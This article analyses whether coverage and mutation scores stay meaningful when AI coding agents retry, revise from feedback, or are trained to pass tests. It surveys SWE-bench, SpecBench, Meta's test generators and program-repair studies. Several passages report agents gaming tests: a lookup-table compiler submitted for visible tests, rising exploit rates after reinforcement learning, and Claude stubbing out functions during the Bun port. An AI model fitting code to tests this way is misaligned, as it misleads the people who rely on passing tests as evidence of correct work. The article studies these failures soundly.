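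There is even less evidence for coverage. Li and colleagues report coverage only for the 211 tasks where they added tests, so readers can't tell from their averages whether the tests for other tasks covered more. Wang, Pradel and Liu tried two tools that write tests to raise coverage, and neither exposed any difference between an accepted patch and its reference patch. However, the tools often failed to run, and the better one produced tests for only 40 of 133 patches.

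The project that a task came from gave some indication of whether wrong patches had been accepted. Yu, Cao and colleagues rejected at least one previously accepted patch in 80% of the tasks from Sphinx, which generates documentation, but in only 28% of those from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A project's tests may be weak in ways that no score for a single patch reflects, or its issues may be harder to understand.

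Both teams have released their data, so researchers could match the two lists of tasks without new experiments. They would do best to count only the patches that the first new tests by Yu, Cao and colleagues reject. The later tests target uncovered lines and surviving mutants, so they are more likely to find errors in tasks that have such gaps. The researchers would also need to account for difficulty, because agents may make more mistakes on complicated fixes, which also have more places where a mutant can survive.

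### The benchmark and its successors in late 2026

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Its staff had audited 138 tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently, and found serious problems in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that wasn't in the issue, and others checked for features that weren't in it. Since OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, the share for the whole benchmark is probably lower. But even if the other 362 tasks had no such problems, about 16% of the benchmark would be affected.

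OpenAI also found that models from three companies had been trained on some of the tasks. GPT-5.2, for example, reproduced one reference patch when given a short piece of the issue. A model that has memorized the developers' fix can submit a correct program even if the tests are weak, so accepted patches may be wrong more often for new issues than on this benchmark.

Researchers still use SWE-bench Verified to study accepted patches that are wrong, as Ma and colleagues did in September 2026. The research group Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" on *SWE-bench Verified*, a page about its own results.

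OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which has larger tasks in several programming languages and shows less sign of having leaked into training data. Its tests don't appear stronger. Yu, Cao and colleagues sampled 150 of its tasks that at least one agent had passed, and their new tests rejected an accepted patch in 97 (65%).

A newer benchmark, *SWEPatchTest* (2026), directly measures whether tests can tell correct patches from incorrect ones. It draws its tasks from SWE-bench Pro and two other collections, and uses a language model to screen out tasks with weak or overly specific tests. Each task has a set of correct patches and a set of incorrect ones. Wu and colleagues report that the best test-writing system produced tests that failed before the reference patch and passed after it in 59% of tasks. Its tests also accepted every correct patch and rejected every incorrect one in only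 9% of tasks. However, the patches were labelled using the original benchmarks' tests, so any incorrect patch that passed those tests is labelled correct here too.

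## Whether the scores keep their meaning when code is fitted to the tests

The agents that wrote patches for SWE-bench did not see the tests used to check their work, and some of the patches that passed were still wrong. In everyday work, a model often has the tests, or at least their results, and keeps working until they pass, either by starting over or by using the error messages to revise a failing program. Its developer may also have trained it with passing tests as the reward.

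Letting the model make fresh attempts affects which programs are accepted, but not the kind of program it writes. Feedback changes what it writes for the current task, and training changes what it writes for every task. The tests can stay the same in all three cases.

### Retrying until an attempt passes

Suppose a model attempts 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. Its attempts are right 90% of the time on the easy tasks and 5% of the time on the hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and catch 80% of the wrong ones (d = 0.8). If the model attempts each task once, the tests accept all 95 correct programs and 21 of the 105 wrong ones, so 18% of the accepted programs are wrong. If it retries each task until an attempt passes, all 200 tasks end with an accepted program, and 41% of those programs are wrong.

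For any single task, retrying does not change the chance that an accepted program is wrong, which is 2% for an easy task and 79% for a hard one. Retrying raises the overall share of accepted programs that are wrong because the first attempt is accepted for 92 of the easy tasks but only 24 of the hard ones, so most later acceptances are on hard tasks.

The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a stronger suite, which lets only a tenth of wrong programs through (d = 0.9).

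| Attempts allowed | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Share wrong | Share wrong, stronger suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 21 | 18% | 10% |
| 2 | 106 | 36 | 25% | 15% |
| 5 | 113 | 61 | 35% | 24% |
| 10 | 117 | 76 | 39% | 30% |
| No limit | 119 | 81 | 41% | 33% |

The stronger suite nearly halves the share of accepted programs that are wrong when the model gets one attempt, but reduces it by less than a fifth when attempts are unlimited. So even if a higher mutation score reflects a real rise in d, that rise reduces the share by less when the model can retry freely.

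The formula for residual error still gives the right answer if p, the share of programs that are wrong before testing, includes every discarded attempt. In the example, p is 0.53 with one attempt per task and 0.77 with unlimited retries, because hard tasks take about four attempts on average and easy ones about one. A team that estimates p from first attempts will therefore be too optimistic about programs accepted after retries. It would do better to record how many attempts each program took, which coverage and mutation score don't show. A program accepted on the first attempt has an 18% chance of being wrong, compared with 57% on the second and 76% on the third.

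Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in real models. They sampled at least 200 programs for each HumanEval task and 50 for each MBPP task, then ran those that passed the benchmarks' original tests on much larger test suites. One accepted program was supposed to pick the positive numbers from a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

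The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved the easy tasks quickly and were left with the hard ones. The rise was steep for Llama 3.1 70B but gradual for the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) gave models 10,000 attempts at each of a set of mathematics problems and also found that correct solutions were rare for many of the problems they could solve.

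Stroebl and colleagues also calculated how many attempts to allow. If accepting a wrong program does four times as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they compared, even with free computing. In the example above, the second attempt adds 11 correct programs and 15 wrong ones, so it does more harm than good even if each wrong program only cancels out the benefit of one correct program.

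Every model faced the same tests, but accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. Some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. Most of this difference came from tasks with poor tests. This supports measuring test quality, because a team could allow fewer retries on those tasks if a mutation score could identify them.

### Revising a program from its test results

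Fresh attempts leave d unchanged because the model learns nothing about the tests between them, but feedback gives it that information. Suppose a model's first delivery function charges 5 for every order and fails the test with a non-member's order of 60. The error message shows that this order should be free. The model may then add the limit of 50 from the rule, but it may instead set the limit at 60 or add a special case for orders of exactly 60. All three versions pass the original two tests, though a fresh attempt would rarely produce either of the wrong ones. Feedback therefore makes wrong programs pass more often, so d falls even though the tests stay the same.

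Feedback also helps models write correct programs, so it can reduce the share of accepted programs that are wrong. On a hard task in the example, a fresh attempt has a 5% chance of being correct and a 19% chance of being wrong but passing. Suppose feedback raises the chance of a wrong program that passes to 38%. If it also raises the chance of a correct program to 20%, the share of accepted programs that are wrong falls from 79% to 66%. If it raises the chance of a correct program only to 6%, that share rises to 86%. Feedback therefore lowers the share only when it multiplies the chance of a correct program by more than it multiplies the chance of a wrong one that passes.

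Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, evaluated one such loop on 449 tasks. One tool wrote a patch, and another wrote a test from the issue and the old code. If the patch failed the test, a model had up to 15 rounds to revise the patch, the test or both. A patch counted as correct if it passed the developers' own tests, which the model did not see.

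With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated test without revision, and 50 of them (22%) were wrong. Another 22 passed after revision, and 14 of those (64%) were wrong. With GPT-4o, 33% of the patches that passed without revision were wrong, compared with 59% of those that passed after revision. For Claude, revision increased the number of resolved tasks by only five, because one of the eight correct patches had already been correct before revision, and revision broke two other patches that had been correct.

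These figures don't prove that seeing the test made wrong patches more likely to pass, because the revised patches all came from tasks on which the first patch had failed, and fresh attempts at those tasks might have been wrong just as often. In one variant, Ahmed and colleagues hid the test and told Claude only whether its patch had passed. Of the 18 patches that passed after revision, 13 were wrong. When they also removed other hints, 8 of 14 were wrong. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the difficulty of the remaining tasks explains a good part of the error.

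Coverage kept some of its meaning in this experiment. Among Claude's passing patches, the generated test ran an average of 95% of the changed lines when the patch was correct and 90% when it was wrong. In one Django task, a page showed stored data in Python's notation instead of JSON. The revised patch converted the data to JSON but showed a placeholder for any value it could not convert, where the hidden test expected the value itself. The generated test used only one value, which converted successfully, so the test never ran the faulty line. A coverage report would have shown that line as not run.

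Still, a wrong patch with 90% of its changed lines covered would pass most minimum coverage scores. Coverage also made up a third of the score the loop used to choose between versions, so the loop was partly selecting for high coverage, when low coverage might have warned that a patch was wrong.

### A program that stores the answers

The limiting case of fitting is a program that contains nothing but the answers to its tests. For the four delivery tests, it could look like this:

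```
def delivery(total, member):
    charges = {(60, False): 0, (10, False): 5,
               (50, False): 0, (10, True): 0}
    return charges[(total, member)]
```

The function passes all four tests and crashes on every other order. Both of its statements run, so line coverage is 100%, and it has no conditions, so no branches are left uncovered. A tool that adds 1 to each number and swaps True and False makes 12 mutants, three for each stored order. Each mutant gives a wrong charge or crashes on at least one of the four orders, so the tests kill all 12. The genuine delivery function also had full coverage and a perfect mutation score on these tests, so the scores can't be used to distinguish the two programs.

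If a version returned a fallback charge for every order outside the table, the mutant that changes that charge would survive, because no test uses such an order. A developer who looked at the surviving mutant would see the problem at once. But with hundreds of stored orders, one survivor would barely lower the score.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to write a C compiler and let them run a set of visible tests as they worked. One agent wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later in the same run, it wrote a program that looked up stored outputs for the tested inputs. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The agent submitted it because the search procedure kept whichever program did best on the visible tests. Such deliberate exploits were rare in the study.

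### Passing as a reward in training

Training with passing tests as the reward can make a model correct more often, as intended, but it also rewards wrong programs that pass. A passing result can therefore become less trustworthy even as the model writes more correct programs. Suppose that before training, 30% of a model's programs are wrong and the tests catch 80% of those. Then 76% of its programs pass, and 8% of the passing ones are wrong. After training, only 15% are wrong, but the tests catch only 40% of those. Now 94% of the programs pass, and 10% of the passing ones are wrong.

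Unlike feedback, training can affect tasks whose tests the model has never seen. If the tests used in training seldom check how a program handles invalid input, a model can learn to leave out input validation. It may then omit the check for negative totals from the delivery function on its first attempt, even if the tests for that task are hidden from it, and a new suite with the same gap would not detect the omission.

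Wrong programs can also enter training that uses no reward. Developers often train models on programs that passed tests, and Stroebl and colleagues point out that some of these programs are wrong but labelled as correct. They expect this to limit what models can learn from such data.

The direct evidence on rewards concerns deliberate exploits. According to Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, further training by reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9% on Thaman's benchmark for agents that use tools. Those figures don't include honest mistakes that happen to pass the tests, so they don't measure the change in d.

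### Repair tools and the strength of their tests

Researchers working on automated program repair encountered code fitted to tests before language models wrote programs. A repair tool takes a program that fails at least one test and searches for a patch that makes every test pass. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2018) calls a patch plausible if it passes all the tests and correct if it fixes the bug and changes nothing else. Plausible patches are often incorrect. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2017) cites a study in which three tools produced passing patches for 47 Java bugs but fixed only nine correctly.

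Xiong and colleagues describe a chart-drawing method that crashed when it had no data. A repair tool patched the method so that it always stopped before drawing anything, and the tests passed because they checked only that nothing crashed. No test can now reach the rest of the method, so line coverage falls if the coverage tool still counts those lines. The unreachable lines don't lower the mutation score, because mutants in code that never runs are equivalent to the original, and the score excludes equivalent mutants.

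The second patch was for a text-replacement loop that crashed on missing values. The tool added a condition that runs or skips the whole loop depending on an unrelated setting, which happened to be on in every test that had passed and off in every test that had failed. The tests produce both outcomes of this condition, so branch coverage gives no reason for suspicion.

By 2018, experiments on C programs, including PHP and grep, had shown that repairs tended to become more reliable as the coverage and mutation score of the test suites rose. The trend was clearest for statement coverage. These results are the best evidence that the scores keep some meaning when a tool searches for code that passes the tests. Here "reliable" means only that the repair broke nothing that had worked before, so a patch could count as reliable without fully fixing the bug.

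Motwani (2021), in *High-Quality Automated Program Repair*, found almost no relationship between coverage and the quality of patches. Motwani ran four repair tools on 357 bugs in five large Java projects and checked the patches with independent tests. Between 13.8% and 41.6% of each tool's patches passed all of them. Larger test suites led to better patches and suites with higher coverage led to worse ones, but both effects were extremely small. Motwani controlled for other factors and judged whether patches worked in general, so these results bear more directly on the errors left in the code than a count of regressions does. The different languages and tools may also explain part of the disagreement.

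More tests helped in a smaller experiment, reported in *Human-In-The-Loop Automatic Program Repair* (2019). The repair tool GenProg used automatically generated suites of 10, 20 or 30 tests. The repaired programs failed an average of 13.8% of the held-out tests when GenProg used 10 tests, and about 10% when it used 20 or 30. GenProg also found fewer repairs as the suites grew, as expected from a stricter filter. However, the experiment varied the number of tests rather than their coverage or mutation scores.

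Adding tests that raise coverage is not enough if their expected values come from the faulty program. Yu, Martinez and colleagues added such tests for 224 Java bugs using EvoSuite, a tool that generates tests to cover as much code as possible. The extra tests often led to different patches but seldom turned a wrong patch into a correct one. Some of the new tests could enforce the bug, so the researchers had to design methods that did not require a patch to pass them all.

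### The gap between visible and held-out tests

Held-out tests, which an agent never uses, show whether its program does more than pass the visible tests. The benchmark by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues has 30 tasks, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. For each task, agents receive a full specification and an average of 59 visible tests, each of which checks one feature. An average of 93 held-out tests per task then use those features together, as real users would.

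Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the held-out tests, depending on how it searched for solutions. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the agent had written separate code for selecting, joining and grouping data, and these parts could not pass information to each other. The gap between visible and held-out scores was generally smaller for stronger models and tended to be larger for larger tasks, although task size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

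Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues attribute the whole gap between visible and held-out test scores to reward hacking, their term for gaming the tests. But programs written from the specification alone would probably also do worse on combinations of features than on single ones, so part of the gap may come from the difficulty of combining features. A second held-out set that checks one feature at a time would separate the two causes, because if a program passed the visible tests but failed new tests of the same kind, the difference would come from fitting.

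The change in the gap as agents keep working is more informative, because the tests stay the same. For Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap started fairly small and grew in the later steps, and the largest gaps also tended to grow. But when the procedure always kept the best version so far, the typical gap stayed roughly level.

An earlier study by the same team found a clearer increase. Agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors. The visible score measured each program's speed on its own, and the hidden score measured the speed of training a whole model that used the program. After 10 steps, the share of tasks with a better visible score was 26 percentage points higher than the share with a better hidden score. After 100 steps, it was 58 points higher. This is good evidence that longer optimisation can make a visible score a worse measure of the real goal, but the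 agents were optimising speed, so the figures don't show how quickly wrong programs start to pass tests.

### Large programs checked against existing suites

Existing test suites can leave the same kinds of gap in very large programs. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision. The developers checked it against a suite of more than 900 programs that compiler writers have long used, and it passed them all. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues then ran the compiler on their own tests, and it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the 299 held-out ones.

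The second figure overstates how well the compiler handles new tests, because 150 of the held-out tests came from the suite that had guided its development. If it passed all of those, it passed only about 66% of the other 149. In most of its failures, the compiler accepted an invalid program that it should have rejected, such as one that calls a function with too many arguments. The development suite contained only valid programs, so the compiler could pass it without checking for such errors. This is the same kind of fault as the delivery function's missing check for negative totals, but on a larger scale.

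Bun's port to Rust was better protected against such fitting. The test suite was older than the new code and written in TypeScript, so it could check both versions without changes. Claude also had the old program as a detailed specification. Sumner says the work then became a loop of test failures and fixes. In two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23, and nobody skipped or deleted a test to get the suite to pass. At an earlier stage, Claude did fit some code to the compiler by replacing functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner stopped this by telling the instances of Claude that reviewed the code to reject elaborate workarounds.

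The 19 known regressions amount to about one for every 50,000 lines added. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig, the old language, and Rust but behaves differently. Three of them would have affected the scores in different ways:

- A call that updates the development server was inside a check that Rust removes from release builds. A coverage tool running on a debug build would count that line as covered. Deleting the call produces a mutant that behaves like the faulty release, so mutation testing could have revealed the missing test.
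- A function crashed on certain text with an odd number of bytes. Tests with an even number would cover the line without any sign of trouble.
- A placeholder of 64, where the old code had used at least 2,048, lowered the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to about 270,000. A mutant that changed 64 to 65 would probably survive, but so would one that changed the correct number slightly, so the survivor would not single out the mistake.

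Sumner's count is a minimum because it covers less than two months after the merge and includes only regressions someone had noticed. The team has since run Bun's parsers 100 billion times on automatically generated inputs, which led to about 15 proposed fixes, though some of those bugs may have come from the old code. Sumner reports the number of assertions in the suite but not its coverage or mutation score, so we can't tell from the port whether either would have predicted the 19 regressions.

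### Varying the scores and the optimisation together

No published experiment with language models appears to have varied both the test suites' scores and the amount of optimisation. Stroebl and colleagues varied the number of attempts but kept the tests the same. Ahmed and colleagues compared patches before and after revision, and measured coverage but did not control it. The repair experiments compared suites with different scores, but did not measure how the effect of a score changed as a tool searched for longer.

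Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues came closest to testing this when they gave agents richer visible tests. They first added tests that combined several features, then tests about as complex as the held-out ones. For the SQL database task, the gap between the visible and held-out pass rates fell from 35 to 9 percentage points when they added the combined tests. For the C compiler it grew by 25 points, and for several other tasks it hardly changed. The database task has only 11 held-out tests, so each one changes the pass rate by about 9 points. The gap can also shrink because the agent fails more of the new visible tests, even if its program is no better. The held-out pass rate alone would be easier to interpret. The experiment also didn't control coverage or mutation score, and combining more features in the tests is not the same as raising either one.

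A direct experiment would give each task several suites with the same number of tests but different mutation scores. Models would try to pass each suite with 1, 10 and 100 fresh attempts, and separately with the same numbers of revisions. Held-out tests would then identify the wrong programs among those that passed. The researchers would have to compare results within each task, since a growing share of hard tasks could otherwise look like a fall in d. They should calculate the scores on both the first attempt and the final program, because revision can change the code until the scores look good.

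If programs that passed higher-scoring suites were less often wrong however many attempts or revisions they took, the scores would still rank suites, but a team would need a separate conversion from score to remaining errors for each number of attempts or revisions. If higher-scoring suites lost this advantage after many revisions but kept it after many fresh attempts, feedback from the tests would be the cause, and a score measured on a first attempt would be a poor guide to the errors left in the program that finally passed.

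## Whether the scores keep their meaning when tests are fitted to the scores

A model can also rework the tests, without changing the program, until their score rises. This may well make the tests stronger, but tests written to kill particular mutants can make the score a worse guide to real faults.

### From a surviving mutant to a new test

Usually, a tool runs the tests, lists the lines they missed or the mutants that survived, and puts the list in the model's next prompt. The model writes more tests, and the cycle repeats until the score stops rising or the budget runs out.

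The original two delivery tests already cover every line and branch, so coverage feedback would not prompt the model to add more. Mutation feedback would prompt it to add the other two tests, bringing the score to 100%, but none of the six mutants would lead it to try a negative total.

*Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* reports mutation scores of about 89% from such a loop on two sets of short Java problems. The loop evidently works as intended, but because it aims to raise the score, we can't use the score to tell how many more real faults the tests would catch.

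### Coverage guidance and mutation guidance at Meta

Meta has built systems of both kinds. TestGen-LLM prompts a model to write tests for lines that the existing tests miss, and keeps those that pass and add coverage. ACH turns an engineer's description of a fault into mutants and tests. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper et al., 2025) describes using ACH to protect privacy. A model received a class, its tests and an example of a past privacy bug, and rewrote the class with a similar bug. ACH kept this mutant only if the existing tests passed on it. The model then assessed whether the mutant behaved differently from the original, and wrote a test intended to pass on the original and fail on the mutant.

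From 10,795 classes, ACH generated 4,660 mutants that it classified as different from the original, and 571 tests that killed mutants. Nearly half of the tests (277) added no line coverage, so a coverage-guided system would have discarded them. Engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed, though they considered only 36% relevant to privacy. ACH's tests killed 15% of the mutants and TestGen-LLM's killed 2.4%, but the comparison favours ACH because it generated its tests to kill those mutants.

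Engineers' approval doesn't show that the tests catch bugs. Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring that in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*. They generated tests from the code before a real change, then ran them on the changed code. They also tried two methods that let the model see the change. One treated the change itself as a mutant. The other inferred the purpose of the change, listed ways it might go wrong, and made mutants from those risks.

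| Aim of the tests | Tests | Failures on the changed code | Failures per 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover new lines (TestGen-LLM) | 1,440 | 14 | 10 |
| Kill mutants (ACH) | 754 | 6 | 8 |
| Pass on the old code, with no coverage requirement | 4,499 | 89 | 20 |
| Tell the new code from the old | 1,621 | 41 | 25 |
| Kill mutants based on the risks of the change | 811 | 52 | 64 |

The difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. Tests with no target failed about twice as often as tests in either row, so neither target made a test more likely to fail on the next change. Mutants based on the risks of a particular change did much better, and seeing the change can explain only part of that advantage.

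These are counts of test failures, not bugs, and most were false alarms. The team raised 41 failures with engineers, who confirmed 8 as bugs, 4 of which would have caused serious failures.

### What a killed mutant adds

A test written to kill a mutant will also fail if someone later makes the same mistake. According to *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025), ACH guarantees that every new test catches a fault that no existing test could, even if the test covers no new line.

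Some of these mistakes are quite realistic. In *MIST-RL*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a function that checks whether rotating a list can put it in order. One mutant never tries rotating the list by a single place. A model's test with the list 3, 4, 5, 1, 2 missed the mutant because that list needs a longer rotation, but a test with the list 2, 1 killed it. A programmer could easily make the same mistake by starting the loop one step too late.

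The best evidence that such feedback helps with real bugs comes from *Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026). In its system, one model writes tests and another writes mutants meant to survive them. Chang and colleagues tried several kinds of feedback on 50 real Java bugs.

| Feedback to the test writer | Bugs detected | Line coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 69% |
| Lines not yet run | 17 | 80% |
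| That mutants had survived, but not which ones | 20 | 78% |
| Surviving mutants from a rule-based tool | 23 | 86% |
| Surviving mutants from the second model | 27 | 88% |

Describing the surviving mutants led to seven more detected bugs than reporting only that some had survived, and ten more than listing the missed lines. In a larger comparison on 200 bugs, the search-based tool EvoSuite covered more lines than the two-model system (69% against 62%) but detected fewer bugs (44% against 67%). The table doesn't control for the number of tests, and the loop writes a test for each surviving mutant, so some of the gain may come from having more tests.

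A more serious limitation is that both models worked from the repaired programs. For example, the layout code of a chart library crashed when a block was wider than its container, and the repair added a call that keeps a width from going below zero. The second model removed that call, which recreated the old bug, and the first model wrote a test to kill the mutant. Someone with only the faulty program would have had no such call to remove. The results therefore show that mutation feedback helps protect correct code from later mistakes, but they are much weaker evidence that it helps find errors already in the code.

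The experiment also shows that a mutation score means little in the middle of such a loop. Over nine turns, the score rose whenever the first model added tests and fell whenever the second added mutants, though the tests had not become worse. Over the same period, the share of real bugs the tests detected rose from 35% to 68%. To find out whether its tests have improved, a team could score them on mutants that the test writer has never seen, as it would check a program on held-out tests.

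### Incidental behaviour

A test can kill a mutant by checking something that nobody requires. Suppose the repaired delivery function reports a negative total with the message "Total cannot be negative", and a tool changes one word of the message. To kill that mutant, a test has to check the exact wording, although the shop's rule requires only an error. The score rises, but the test is no better at catching wrong charges, and it will fail when someone improves the message.

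Becker and colleagues found many tests of this sort when they examined 600 failures by hand. Some required a function to make a certain number of calls, or a data structure to list its entries in a fixed order. Others relied on private methods. Becker and colleagues don't compare how often coverage guidance and mutation guidance lead to such tests, so it isn't clear that trying to raise a mutation score makes the problem worse. Models may write such tests even when they aren't trying to raise the score.

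### Inputs that the tests never try

A suite can also reach a high score and still leave out whole classes of input. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* examined this on 895 complex Java functions. Four models each wrote tests for every function using four strategies, which produced 14,320 test files. About 28% were unusable, mostly because they didn't compile, failed when run or were placeholders. The researchers analysed the rest.

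For each parameter, they listed values worth trying: null (no object), an empty text or list, zero, a negative number, true and false, and values around any constant that the code compares with the parameter. For the delivery function, the list would include totals of 0, below 0, below 50, exactly 50 and above 50. The four delivery tests have a perfect mutation score but try only the last three. Someone who didn't know the shop's rule could therefore have used the list to find the missing negative total.

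The models' tests included true and false in over 93% of cases where they applied, but null in only 34.8%, negative numbers in 23.8% and empty values in 38.8%. The researchers also emptied each catch block, the code that handles an error, to see whether any test failed. The average score was 0.100, meaning a test failed for about one block in ten. The score was 0.312 for the default branches of "switch" statements.

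The standard mutation tool PIT gave catch blocks a far better score, 0.445. That score is hard to interpret because PIT could make mutants for only 45.3% of the catch blocks. For every type of code with a published PIT score, the score is almost identical to the share of that code PIT could mutate.

In this study, the model first planned its tests and then got one extra round of mutation feedback, so the fair comparison is with planning alone. The fourth strategy was Panta, a tool that uses coverage feedback and an analysis of the paths through the code. The table gives GPT-5.4's results as percentages. The first three rows show how often the tests tried an input, and the last three show how well they checked the program's choices.

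| | Code only | Plan | Plan and mutation feedback | Panta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null inputs | 33 | 66 | 69 | 26 |
| Empty inputs | 49 | 40 | 55 | 32 |
| Inputs of zero | 56 | 76 | 81 | 50 |
| "If" conditions | 72 | 63 | 67 | 69 |
| Default branches | 36 | 34 | 35 | 43 |
| Deliberately raised errors | 62 | 49 | 56 | 65 |

Most of the improvement on null inputs came from planning. Feedback helped more with empty inputs and with negative numbers, where the rate rose from 43% to 62%. It did little for catch blocks, where GPT-5.4 went from 11% to 13%, while Panta reached 18%. One likely reason is that the feedback came from PIT, which had no mutants for more than half of those blocks. A model also has to trigger an exception to test them.

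Across the four models, feedback raised the share of unusable test files from 21.5% to 26.6%. Each column leaves out unusable files, so the strategies are not compared on exactly the same functions, and small differences between them may not mean much.

An untried input doesn't always matter. The lists come mainly from the parameters' types, so they include null even where no caller would ever pass it. The researchers' program also couldn't work out the value of 29% of the arguments, so it may have missed some inputs that the tests did try. The study doesn't measure real bugs, so it doesn't show how many errors the tests miss because of these omissions.

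### Training models to kill mutants

Researchers can also train a model by rewarding it for killing mutants, instead of showing it the surviving mutants each time. The reward needs safeguards, since a test that fails on every program would otherwise kill every mutant. *GRPO with State Mutations* (2026), on tests for hardware designs, gives no reward for killed mutants until a test plan achieves basic functionality. *Code-A1* (2026) trains a code writer and a test writer against each other, and measures the tests by multiplying their accuracy by their mutation score.

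In *Ockhamareto*, Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026) based 80% of their main reward on mutation score and 20% on the share of tests that pass on the correct program, with a bonus for small test suites. They left coverage out because a model could earn a coverage reward with empty checks, such as asserting that a result exists. They trained the model on mutants of Python library functions, then tried its tests on programming contest problems, where the faulty programs were human contestants' submissions.

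| Training of the test writer | Tests that pass on the correct program | Wrong programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 12% |
| Mutation score of the whole suite | 21% | 10% |
| Newly killed mutants, test by test (MIST-RL) | 64% | 32% |
| Ockhamareto | 62% | 45% |

Training on mutants can clearly carry over to real faults. But the share of valid tests rose about as steeply as the share of wrong programs rejected, so much of the gain over the untrained model may come from learning to write valid tests. The last two rows are stronger evidence, because Ockhamareto's tests rejected considerably more wrong programs than MIST-RL's, even though there were fewer of them and they were no more often valid. Since both methods reward killed mutants, the comparison can't show that mutants are a better training target than something else.

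In the second row, the simplest reward raised the mutation score on library functions from 14.5% to 18.9%, while the share of wrong contest programs rejected fell from 11.6% to 10.0%. The changes are small, but they suggest that tests rewarded for a higher mutation score may not catch more errors.

Zhu and colleagues tested the original MIST-RL on model-written programs. They started with CodeRM-8B, a model already trained to write tests, and rewarded it for each test that killed a mutant no earlier test had killed. On the 164 HumanEval+ problems, the mutation score of its tests rose from 45.5% to 74.0%. Someone who used those scores as d, with p at 0.3, would conclude that the chance of a passing program being wrong had fallen from 19% to 10%.

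The tests were then used to pick the best of ten programs that Llama 3 8B wrote for each problem. For the 115 problems where at least one of the ten was correct, the tests picked a correct program 75 times before the training on mutants and 80 times after it. With 20 programs to choose from, the number rose only from 101 to 103. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, had a higher mutation score than CodeRM-8B (58.7%), but its tests picked a correct program less often, for 73 problems with ten programs and 91 with 20.

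These results don't give a value for d, because picking the best program is a different task from rejecting wrong ones. Still, if the tests had improved as much at exposing the model's errors as at killing mutants, they should have recovered more than 5 of the 40 problems where they had passed over a correct program. Zhu and colleagues could measure the difference directly by running the tests from before and after training on the wrong programs among those candidates, then comparing the share each set rejects with its mutation score.

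## Other ways to estimate the errors that remain

A team that converts a mutation score into an error rate has to assume that its tests catch real errors about as often as they kill mutants. Several other methods avoid that assumption. They run new tests on accepted programs, compare how different programs behave, or measure how often new inputs still produce new behaviour.

### Checking a random sample of accepted programs

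The most direct method is to run held-out tests on a random sample of the programs that passed their tests. If 5 of 100 sampled programs fail, the estimated error rate is 5%, and the standard 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6% to 11.3%.

If none of the 100 fails, the rate may still be above zero. When a share x of accepted programs is wrong, a sample of 100 contains no wrong program with probability (1 − x)^100. That probability is 5% when x is 2.95%, so the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3%. For n programs without a failure, the limit is about 3 ÷ n. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, a team needs 299 programs without a failure, and for 0.1% it needs 2,995.

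The sample has to represent the programs the team accepts, including those that passed only after retries, since these are wrong more often. The estimate applies to the whole group and doesn't show which programs are wrong. If the team uses the failures to repair its programs or improve its model, it needs new held-out tests for the next estimate.

The estimate includes only errors that the held-out tests can catch. If they catch a share h of the wrong programs in the sample and never reject a correct one, the true rate is the observed rate divided by h. If h is 0.5, the 3% limit becomes 6%.

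Nobody knows h exactly, but a small mistake in h changes the estimate much less than the same mistake in d, the share of wrong programs that the original tests catch. With p at 0.3, raising d from 0.90 to 0.98 lowers the estimated error rate of passing programs from 4.1% to 0.8%. If 4% of sampled programs fail the held-out tests, raising h from 0.90 to 0.98 lowers the estimate only from 4.4% to 4.1%.

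However, h may be low, because the original tests have already removed the errors that are easiest to catch. On SWE-bench Verified, the share of accepted patches that counted as wrong ranged from about 8% to over 30%, depending on the check. Coverage and mutation testing can help raise h. A coverage report on the sampled programs shows which code the held-out tests never run and therefore can't reveal errors in. A surviving mutant may point to a missing input or a weak assertion.

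Held-out tests can also reject correct programs. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) reports a pilot in which 19 of 20 model-written programs passed a set of hidden tests. The other failed because the tests required a particular result for a negative number, although the task description didn't say what the result should be. If that program counts as correct, the pilot found no errors in 20 programs, which is still consistent with an error rate of up to 14%.

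### Disagreement between programs

Held-out tests need correct expected results, which may not exist. Valentin and colleagues instead have a model write several programs for the same task independently and run them on the same inputs. If two programs return different outputs for an input with only one right answer, at least one is wrong.

They define incoherence as the probability that two such programs differ on a random input. Let E be the probability that one program's output on a random input is wrong. Two outputs can differ only if the first program is wrong, the second is wrong, or both are. The probability of that is at most E + E, so

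incoherence ≤ 2E, which means E ≥ incoherence ÷ 2

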